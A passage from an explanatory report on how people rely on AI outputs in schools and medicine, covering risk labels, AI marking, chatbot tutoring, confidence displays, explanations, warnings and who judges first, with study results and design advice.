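| Low risk | 83% | about 97% | 25 |

About seven in ten pupils labelled "high risk" graduated on time, but a teacher could easily take the label to mean that a pupil will probably fail to graduate. The "low risk" label is also misleading. It was right about 97% of the time, but so many pupils had it that they made up more than a third of those who didn't graduate on time. Some pupils had no score because the state lacked data on them, for example from the previous year, and the department had to warn schools that a blank didn't mean a pupil was safe.

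The scores understated pupils' chances of graduating on time. According to the department, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that about 80% of white pupils with a score of about 35 graduated on time. Non-white pupils with the same 80% chance had scores of about 60. The scores still ranked pupils usefully, with an AUC of 0.80, but a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk. Pupils with disabilities and those from poorer families were at the same disadvantage.

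This finding can be reconciled with a 2023 investigation by The Markup, a news site, which reported that the state's own analysis had found far more false alarms among black pupils than white ones. More black pupils had low scores, so more of those who went on to graduate fell below the cut-off, even though DEWS overstated white pupils' risk by more.

There is little evidence of how teachers understood the risk labels. School counsellors were the main users, and they used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The state advised schools to start with the high-risk group, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state didn't prescribe what to do next and that nobody systematically recorded what help the pupils received.

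Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. These pupils were almost identical except for their label, so a difference in graduation rates would probably be due to the label and whatever help came with it. The high-risk label appeared to raise on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, but only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off to compare, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. The comparison also can't measure the label's effect on pupils with very low scores, who may have needed different help.

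The researchers also doubt that schools need individual scores. They built one model with all the data and another with only facts about schools and districts, then compared the 11% of pupils that each ranked as most at risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the first group and 68% in the second. They argue that extra help would do as much good in either group, assuming that it works equally well for anyone with a real risk of not graduating. The individual scores did pick out about a fifth more of the pupils who wouldn't graduate on time, and the school-level model overlooks struggling pupils at successful schools. Still, the individual model's advantage is fairly small for a system that needs so much personal data.

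Wisconsin withdrew DEWS in October 2023. The department told school districts in a letter that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and pupils.

### When a teacher checks an AI's marks

Schools that use AI for marking usually promise that a teacher will check the result. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, found a tiny average difference between AI and human marks, so the AI's marks may need little correction on average. But a small average difference doesn't show that individual marks are accurate. If an AI gave half the class a mark too many and the other half a mark too few, the average difference would be zero even though every mark would be wrong.

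Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct such mistakes. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, telling some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were correct. Some teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. The rest saw only one correct part, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

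| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% difference after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 points, or 14%. For the lenient mark, the AI label made no significant difference.

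The teachers' errors in every group matter more than the label. The suggested mark was 3 points away from the fair mark, and the teachers' marks were still off by between 1.4 and 1.9 points on average, even though the checklist almost provided the right answer. The suggestion seems to have anchored them whoever it came from. The experiment can't prove this, because no group marked the exercise without seeing a suggestion, and some teachers may have disagreed with the checklist's arithmetic.

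The researchers suggest that the difference arises because teachers see strictness as a sign of competence in an AI. Their data fit this explanation poorly, since teachers rated the human marker's ability higher than the AI's in both the harsh and the lenient case. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* also reports that younger, better-qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The effect was clear within those groups, but the paper advises caution about the differences between groups because some of the margins of error overlap. This evidence doesn't justify choosing markers by age, but it does give schools reason not to assume that their keenest AI users are their best checkers.

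Scepticism about AI did not protect the teachers as a whole either. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. Real marking has no checklist, and teachers often do it late at night with 60 scripts to go, which might make them rely on the AI more. But a teacher who knows the pupil may be quicker to notice that a mark looks wrong.

### Students who practise with a chatbot

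Students using a chatbot to learn have to judge both its answers and their own understanding, usually without knowing the subject well enough to do either. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam without AI.

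| Practised with | Practice score compared with books only | Exam score compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

The practice scores measured what a student could do together with the chatbot, so they were a poor measure of what the student had learned. A teacher who saw only those scores would have thought both groups were doing extremely well. The students also misjudged how they had done. Those with the standard chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam, when they hadn't.

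Many students asked the standard chatbot for the solution, although it got these problems right only about half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would raise practice scores further but wouldn't necessarily help with the exam, because students can still copy a correct solution without thinking it through. The tutoring version avoided the harm and raised practice scores much more than the standard chatbot did, but its users did no better on the exam than students with books.

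One experiment in one subject can't settle how chatbots affect learning, and there are few other good experiments. A Stanford review of research on AI in education examined many papers, but few could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

### What a school should do before an output affects a pupil

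Before using AI-text detectors, a school should write down what help each assignment allows, including whether students may use AI to correct or translate their own writing. If a detector flags an essay, the teacher should check that the file contained only the student's prose and enough of it for the tool to work. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision history and any AI use the student has disclosed, and asking the student to explain the work. None of this evidence is conclusive, because a student can type out a chatbot's essay by hand, and a nervous student may explain their own essay badly. The school should not impose any penalty, including withholding a grade, unless the other evidence is sufficient without the detector's score. It should also check privacy rules before uploading anyone's work.

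A school that uses risk labels should find out what share of its own pupils with each label graduated on time, and print that share beside the label. Staff should look separately at pupils with no score and at those whose circumstances have changed since the data were collected. The school should also decide in advance what help a high-risk label leads to and record who received it, because it has no good reason to label pupils if it has no help to offer.

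Before using AI marks, teachers should mark a sample of scripts without seeing the AI's marks, then compare the two sets of marks script by script. The sample should include many scripts near the pass mark, where a one-point error can change the result, and some correct but unusual answers. A pupil who appeals should get a fresh mark from a teacher who hasn't seen the AI's.

When pupils practise with a chatbot, a short test without it every week or two would show them and their teacher what they can do alone. The school should use the test results, not the practice scores, to decide who moves on to the next topic.

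## Choosing what users see: confidence, explanations and warnings

Whoever builds or buys a tool has to choose what it shows users, such as whether to print a graduation rate beside a risk label. The screen can also show how confident the software is, why it gave its answer, and a warning that it makes mistakes. Any of these can change how often people follow the tool. Helping people tell which outputs to follow is harder and usually more useful. In the invented test of a skin tool, the nurses got more cases wrong by following it on the wrong lesions than by following it too often.

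A buyer can tell the two effects apart by testing the tool with and without the addition. If people accept more right advice with it but also more wrong advice, the addition has probably just made the tool more persuasive.

### Confidence in numbers, words and colours

A confidence display is meant to direct people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Numbers give the most detail, but people interpret them differently. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. Words are easier to take in, though "high" could mean 80% or 99%. Colours can show confidence in several options at once. In Tejeda Lemus et al., *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, darker hues marked the answers in which the AI had more confidence.

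A low-confidence label is useful only if the user has a better option than following the tool. Suppose a tool is right about 85 of 100 cases. It marks 70 cases as high confidence and 30 as low confidence, and gets 66 of the first group and 19 of the second right. A doctor who would get 21 of the 30 low-confidence cases right by herself should follow the tool on the 70 and her own judgement on the 30, for a total of 87 right. A patient who would get only 15 of the 30 right would total 81 by doing the same, four fewer than if he had followed the tool throughout. A low-confidence label shown to him should therefore include the name of someone to ask.

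Fregosi and colleagues tested the effect of misleading confidence labels. They gave 184 members of the public 20 difficult logic puzzles. People answered each one alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer marked high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was right half the time. Its help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label suited the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading.

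Both too much and too little confidence in the advice harmed people's decisions. When wrong advice came with high confidence, people were 0.46 times as likely to abandon a right answer as to keep it, compared with 0.14 times when confidence was low. When right advice came with low confidence, people were about six times as likely to keep a wrong answer as to correct it, compared with about half as likely when confidence was high.

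A satisfaction survey would be unlikely to reveal any of this. On a four-point usefulness scale, participants rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Their ratings depended much less on whether the confidence matched the truth (2.21 when it did, 2.09 when it didn't).

Fregosi and colleagues found the 20-point difference by comparing puzzles rather than tools, so it doesn't measure what a buyer would gain from a better-calibrated tool. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and those with misleading labels may have been harder. Even a perfectly calibrated tool that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence will get about ten wrong, and the confidence label will make those ten more convincing.

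People also respond to confidence levels that are unrelated to accuracy. The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* balanced its claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants had no way of knowing that they should ignore the certainty figure, and they accepted 63% of high-certainty predictions and 47% of low-certainty ones.

Whoever introduces a tool should check its confidence labels against a few hundred past cases before showing them to anyone. If "high" answers were right 95% of the time and "low" answers 60%, the label is worth showing. If the figures were 86% and 83%, it will only distract people. Once the tool is in use, the label is failing if people accept "high" answers more often than "low" ones even though the "high" answers are no more accurate.

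### A traffic light for doctors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a confidence display on 72 physicians. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard sets of medical test questions, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

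According to the trial's registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software bases the colour on the average rating.

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the benchmarks.
- Orange means that it is above that level but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident.

These rules make the light easy to misread. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three ratings are 95%, 88% and 84%. The average is 89%, so the light is red, even though all three models rate the recommendation as very probably right. Red means "check this one more carefully than usual", and a doctor who took it to mean "wrong" would reject good advice. Green is probably rare, because a single rating of 99% turns the light orange.

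The plan names Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the raters, so one of the three was the model that gave the advice. That matters less in this trial than it would in a hospital, because the researchers had planted the errors. A model may well rate its own mistakes highly, and other models may make the same ones. Teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were misled far more often when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, and a light of this kind could turn green in those cases.

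The 7.6 points are a difference in a broad score across all six cases, which included the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the choice of next steps. They don't show whether the physicians caught more errors, made better use of the right advice, or both. The same group saw both the benchmark figure and the light, so their effects can't be separated. The plan also required at least ten hours of training in using language models, which many doctors won't have had. Still, Qazi and colleagues found a benefit in a randomised trial with professionals, and a hospital could reasonably try the idea if it counted the wrong recommendations that doctors accept.

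### When explanations make checking easier

Explanations can include links to the documents behind an answer, as well as the heat maps, similar cases and written reasons that Xu and colleagues tested on moles.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) theorize that an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than working it out. In their experiments, people weighed the effort of checking against the reward. If software tells a tenant that she can leave early and highlights the clause in her contract, she can check the answer by reading the clause, which takes a minute. But an explanation of why a mole looks dangerous doesn't make the answer that easy for a lay person to check.

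The opposing view is that explanations persuade people even when the explanations are false. Written reasons misled lay people about moles in this way. In an older and much-cited experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that treated being 80 or older as a sign of pneumonia. These predictions cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps that showed the model relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

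That result is consistent with the theory. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced the software's output but not how the software interpreted that part, so a clinician still has to read the X-ray herself. The two views differ more over how often the explanations used in practice make checking easy, and the experiments from 2026 suggest that this depends on the task.

#### The same kind of explanation on different tasks

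*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people answered law-school admission questions more accurately when they saw a language model's written reasons along with the AI's answer. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer, and accepted 89% of its right answers, compared with 63%. The reasons therefore did more than persuade people to agree with the AI. Explanations by human experts helped less, and showing the AI's probability for each option didn't raise accuracy.

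On visual puzzles, where people had to infer a missing shape from a pattern, none of the additions made a clear difference. People shown written reasons corrected 16% of the AI's errors and those shown probabilities corrected 37.5%, but each group had only 20 people, so even that gap could be due to chance. In a separate test with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on such puzzles from 37% to 50%. Then adding a written explanation or heat map barely changed accuracy, which was 49%, but made people more confident.

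A likely reason for the difference is that readers can compare a verbal argument with a verbal question line by line, but to check a paragraph about shapes they have to solve much of the puzzle again. Access to the facts can't explain the difference, because both tasks contain everything needed to find the answer. But the experiments also used different models, and the one that explained the law-school questions was newer and may have written better reasons.

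Radiologists also benefited from written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases, each with a scan. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5 points, and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance.

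Part of that advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain answer, and 65% when it gave a list of diagnoses and only the top one counted. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for asking for step-by-step reasons than for the idea that reading them helps doctors catch errors. A trade summary, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, reports that the lists made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is a problem because doctors are trained to think in such lists and would probably ask for them.

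#### Evidence within reach

People seldom follow links to sources, even though the links could help them check an AI's answers. In earlier research cited by *Show me the evidence*, only 10% to 28% of participants clicked. In the paper's own study, 208 lay people had up to five minutes for each of eight claims, with the documents one click away on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and 64% opened every document.

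Participants used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones, a much wider gap than in many experiments with lay people. But they could easily reject a prediction by choosing "do more research", without having to find the right answer. Everyone had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much that access reduced overreliance.

Adding written reasons did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong predictions, perhaps because the reasons summarised documents that were mostly sound. But people checked the evidence less: 83% of those who saw only the verdict and its certainty opened all of it, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw written reasons. A designer who wants people to read the evidence should put it above the summary and count how many people open it. The study hid the documents' sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign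 of a respectable source, so a real tool should name its sources.

#### Explanations that shift responsibility or win undeserved support

A clear explanation may also make people see the AI as responsible for the decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether cars were priced above or below $15,000, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right half the time. Some also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. People who found the AI more transparent held it more responsible for the outcome, and those who held it more responsible changed more right answers to wrong ones.

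This evidence on responsibility is more direct than that from the experiments on "cognitive surrender", but it is mostly correlational because the researchers randomised only who saw explanations. The explanations made the AI seem somewhat more transparent, but people who saw them did not clearly abandon more right answers than those who did not. Someone inclined to trust machines might find the AI transparent, hold it responsible and follow its errors without any of these causing the others.

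The most worrying result concerns explanations in which every fact is correct. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most people pass, it was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

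In one study, researchers showed 83 people eight of a model's predictions of candidates' exam results, with varying amounts of detail. The fullest display included the model's accuracy, charts of the candidate's grades and test scores, and three similar candidates with their real exam results. None of this revealed how the model worked, and the charts wrongly suggested that it used grades. People who saw the full display agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. They followed 89% of its wrong predictions, while the others followed 75%.

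Among those who saw the least detail, 43% remarked on a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model was doing. A user who sees one case at a time would find it very hard to notice a pattern across cases, so an organisation can't rely on explanations to expose discrimination and has to compare the tool's results for different groups itself. It should also remove any item on the screen that would look the same to a user whether the prediction was right or wrong.

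### Three kinds of warning

Many chatbots display a standing disclaimer that their answers may be wrong. It appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help users tell them apart. At best, it makes users more careful in general. A tool can instead remind users that it can make mistakes when they are about to make a decision, or state its known limits, such as the kinds of photos on which it often fails.

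*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested general warnings in three experiments. People judged whether images of cells showed an invented disease, based on which of two colours was more common. An AI labelled each of the 60 images and was always wrong about the ten that belonged to one type. The warning appeared once, before the task.

| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors on images the AI got wrong |
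|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None about accuracy | 29% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can reduce human error | about 30% |
| | The same, but AI can be biased and wrong | about 17% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can reduce human error | 35% |
| | The same, but AI can be biased and wrong | 32% |
| | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend telling people an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their first experiment supports this only weakly, because the difference between telling people "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant. A general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment, but the same warning had no significant effect during AI use in the third. After the AI was switched off, people who had read the warning repeated the AI's mistake on 15% of the relevant images, compared with 24% for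 those who had not, but this difference wasn't significant either.

People without AI made almost no errors, so the task was easy and a glance at the colours would have been enough to check the AI. Even so, people with AI advice got about a third of the misleading images wrong, whether or not they were warned. Most of them knew that the AI made errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Knowing how often a tool is wrong evidently doesn't lead people to check the right cases.

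A statement of known limits ought to do better, because it describes the cases to check. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK who judged the predictions of a skin-cancer AI. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction a great deal. The statement had a small and inconsistent effect on trust in individual predictions, and no detectable effect on overall trust once the researchers allowed for differences such as how trusting people were to begin with.

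Trust also didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues measured how people felt about the predictions, not what they would have done about the mole, so the statement might have affected decisions in ways they didn't measure. The statement was also hard to act on, because a person looking at one photo can't tell whether a slightly brighter version would have produced a different result. An instruction such as "Take three photos and see a doctor if the results differ" would have given users a way to act on the same limitation.

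Reminders at the moment of decision are most likely to help if they appear only on risky cases. Suppose a tool is wrong about ten of 100 lesions, and six of those errors are on the 20 photos that show hair on the lesion. If every photo carried a reminder, the tool would be wrong on only one in ten of them, and people would soon learn to ignore the reminder. If only the 20 photos with hair carried one, the tool would be wrong on six of those 20. Of these experiments, the doctors' traffic light comes closest to such a reminder, because it changed from case to case. Matschak and colleagues suggest a fixed line instead, "Final decision authority remains with you", but didn't test it.

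Software should refuse a case when it can detect that the case falls outside a known limit. A skin app that isn't meant for children could ask the patient's age before it takes a photo, so that a parent would not need to have read the instructions.

### Matching the display to the user

The table lists what to show, depending on who the user is and how hard an answer is to check. "Trial" means an experiment tested the choice or its main alternative on people, and "inference" means the advice follows from other findings.

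| User | Cost of checking | What to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay person | Low: the evidence fits on the screen | The evidence first, with named sources, then a short summary | Trial that people open it (*Show me the evidence*); inference that it reduces overreliance |
| Lay person | Low: a verbal argument that needs no outside facts | Step-by-step reasons | Small trial (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*) |
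| Lay person | High: checking takes expert knowledge, as with a mole | What to do next and whom to see, without persuasive reasons | Trial that written reasons increase the harm from wrong advice (Xu and colleagues); inference that a referral works better |
| Professional new to the tool | Low: the finding is visible in the scan or file | Step-by-step reasons that point to the finding | Trial, though the advice itself was also more accurate (Spitzer and colleagues) |
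| Professional new to the tool | High: checking takes tests or a specialist | The tool's accuracy and a rating of each answer by other models | Trial with planted errors (Qazi and colleagues); inference outside medicine |
| Anyone | Either | Confidence, but only if it separates right from wrong answers on local cases | Trial that misleading labels do harm (Fregosi and colleagues); inference that a local check prevents it |
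| Anyone | Either | The error rate before first use, never as the only safeguard | Trials with mixed results (Vicente and Matute) |
| Anyone | Either | Known limits as instructions, or a block on unsuitable cases | Inference; the trial of a plain statement measured only trust (Ventura and colleagues) |

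## Choosing who judges first and who decides

Whoever introduces a tool chooses when its users see the advice. A nurse can see the software's assessment of a lesion before she makes her own, afterwards, or only if the two differ. The software can also decide some cases without her.

### Eight procedures

- AI-first. The tool gives its answer, and the user confirms or changes it.
- Human-first. The user records an answer, sees the tool's answer, and then keeps or changes her own.
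- Advice on request. The user works on the case alone and asks for the tool's answer if she wants it.
- Advice only on disagreement. The user records an answer, and the software alerts her only if its own is different.
- A second human reader. Two people judge the case separately, and a third person or a meeting settles any disagreement. The tool can take the place of one reader.
- Automatic handling of clear cases. The software decides the cases in which it is most confident and passes the rest to a person.
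- The tool alone. The software decides every case, and a person gets involved only if somebody complains.
- No tool. This is the best choice if the tool is less accurate than its users and misses the same cases, or if nobody can act on its output.

An organisation can use several of these arrangements. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* gives the example of a trauma centre where AI reviews chest X-rays first overnight, but doctors judge first when the centre is teaching trainees.

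### Why answering first might help, and whom

A user who answers first has to draw on her own knowledge before the tool's answer can anchor her. She also finds out when she and the tool disagree, which is a reason to look again. How good a reason depends on how much she knows. Suppose a yes-or-no tool is right in a share *a* of cases, the user alone is right in a share *h*, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the tool is right is:

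*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

When a user disagrees with a tool that is right 85% of the time, the chance that the tool is right is 50% if she is equally accurate and 71% if she is right 70% of the time. If she is guessing, it is still 85%, the same as before she disagreed. A man who knows nothing about moles therefore learns nothing from disagreeing with an app, and answering first could harm him if he then defends his guess. It would be more useful to ask him what he has noticed, such as itching or growth.

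### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people so that they think before deciding. They showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in each meal and swap it for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but in a quarter of the photos it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

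Some designs showed the advice at once. The forcing designs made people click to see it, answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, though they still did much worse on those photos than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% with forcing, so they also made less use of good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than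 a 30-second wait, although people often cite it in support of human-first procedures.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got the whole swap right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it and from 3% to 6% among those who don't, though the second increase could be due to chance. The researchers worry that forcing widens the gap between the groups. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the gap may be smaller than they suggest.

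Users mildly disliked forcing. They found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. However, their willingness to use the system often, rated on a five-point scale, did not differ significantly between forcing (3.62) and immediate advice (3.78). Only people who enjoy mental effort clearly preferred immediate advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which would also annoy users less.

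### Newer tests of the order

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that people may abandon a good first judgement after receiving advice. The researchers gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements. A supposed AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating of the last case contradicted the witnesses.

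In that last case, 66.2% of the human-first group judged correctly before they saw the AI's rating, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group, who had already seen it. After the human-first group saw the rating and could confirm or change their answer, 43.2% were right. At the same step, 34.2% of the AI-first group were right, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong answer. The paper's counts imply that 43% of the human-first group and 46% of the AI-first group settled on "medium", so the wrong advice mostly made people unsure. An organisation that uses a human-first procedure should save each person's first answer, so that a supervisor can see when someone changes a good judgement for a worse one.

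Experts also move towards advice after committing to an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had made their own estimate moved, on average, about halfway to the AI's. Under time pressure, they gave the AI's estimate more weight (0.48 instead of 0.41) and their own less. Moving halfway is sensible if the two estimates are about equally good, but time pressure is no reason to trust the AI more.

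Doctors working with a chatbot did at least as well when it gave its analysis first as when they gave theirs first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% without AI. The 3-point gap could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, order made little difference to physicians' final accuracy.

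One reason may be that the chatbot anchored on the physicians' answers. When it received those answers along with the case, its own list contained all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. This happened even though it had been instructed to disregard them. A doctor who wants an independent opinion from a chatbot should therefore leave her own diagnosis out of the prompt.

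*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-person experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have worsened automation bias or contributed to "alert fatigue" among physicians. Having users judge first is most likely to be worth the extra time when they know the subject and are not much less accurate than the tool.

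### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

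| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than people | −0.54 |

In one earlier experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and the AI was 73% accurate. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and the AI was 73% accurate. Together they reached 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

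These averages mostly reflect one procedure, in which a person makes the final decision after receiving the AI's input. More than 95% of the systems worked this way, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Results also varied greatly between experiments.

Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at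 each stage.

Medical studies give similar results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. An exception is *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 videos of lesions from colonoscopies. The AI's advice influenced them more when it was right than when it was wrong (odds ratios of 3.48 and 1.85), and endoscopists with the advice outperformed both the AI alone and endoscopists alone.

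Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone isn't always the right standard. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) objects that this standard doesn't account for the size of the gain or what it takes to achieve it. A hospital that has to leave the decision to a doctor also needs to compare the doctor with the tool to the doctor without it, and the average result on that comparison is good.

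### Choosing by accuracy and by errors

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose choosing a procedure by two facts: whether the person or the tool is more accurate, and whether they make different errors. The second fact matters because a person who is wrong about the same cases as the tool can't correct it, however carefully she checks. Combined with the evidence above, the two facts suggest roughly these choices:

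| | Mostly the same errors | Mostly different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tool clearly more accurate | Tool alone, with a person for complaints | Tool handles clear cases, and people take the kinds it gets wrong |
| About equal | Whichever is cheaper | Both judge separately, and a third person settles disagreements |
| Person clearly more accurate | No tool | Human-first, or advice only on disagreement |

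An organisation can find out which row and column apply by having its staff and the tool judge the same cases separately, then counting which cases each gets right. Staff must not see the tool's answers, because they may adopt its errors, as the raters studied by Shi and colleagues seem to have done. In diagnosis, people and AI often make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that when AI failed, people often knew the right answer, and that groups of several people and several AI models were the most reliable.

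#### Breast screening in Germany

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the German screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used AI software. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" before anyone read them. It also raised an alert when a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious.

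| Software's rating | Scans | What the radiologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 154,891 | Recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers |
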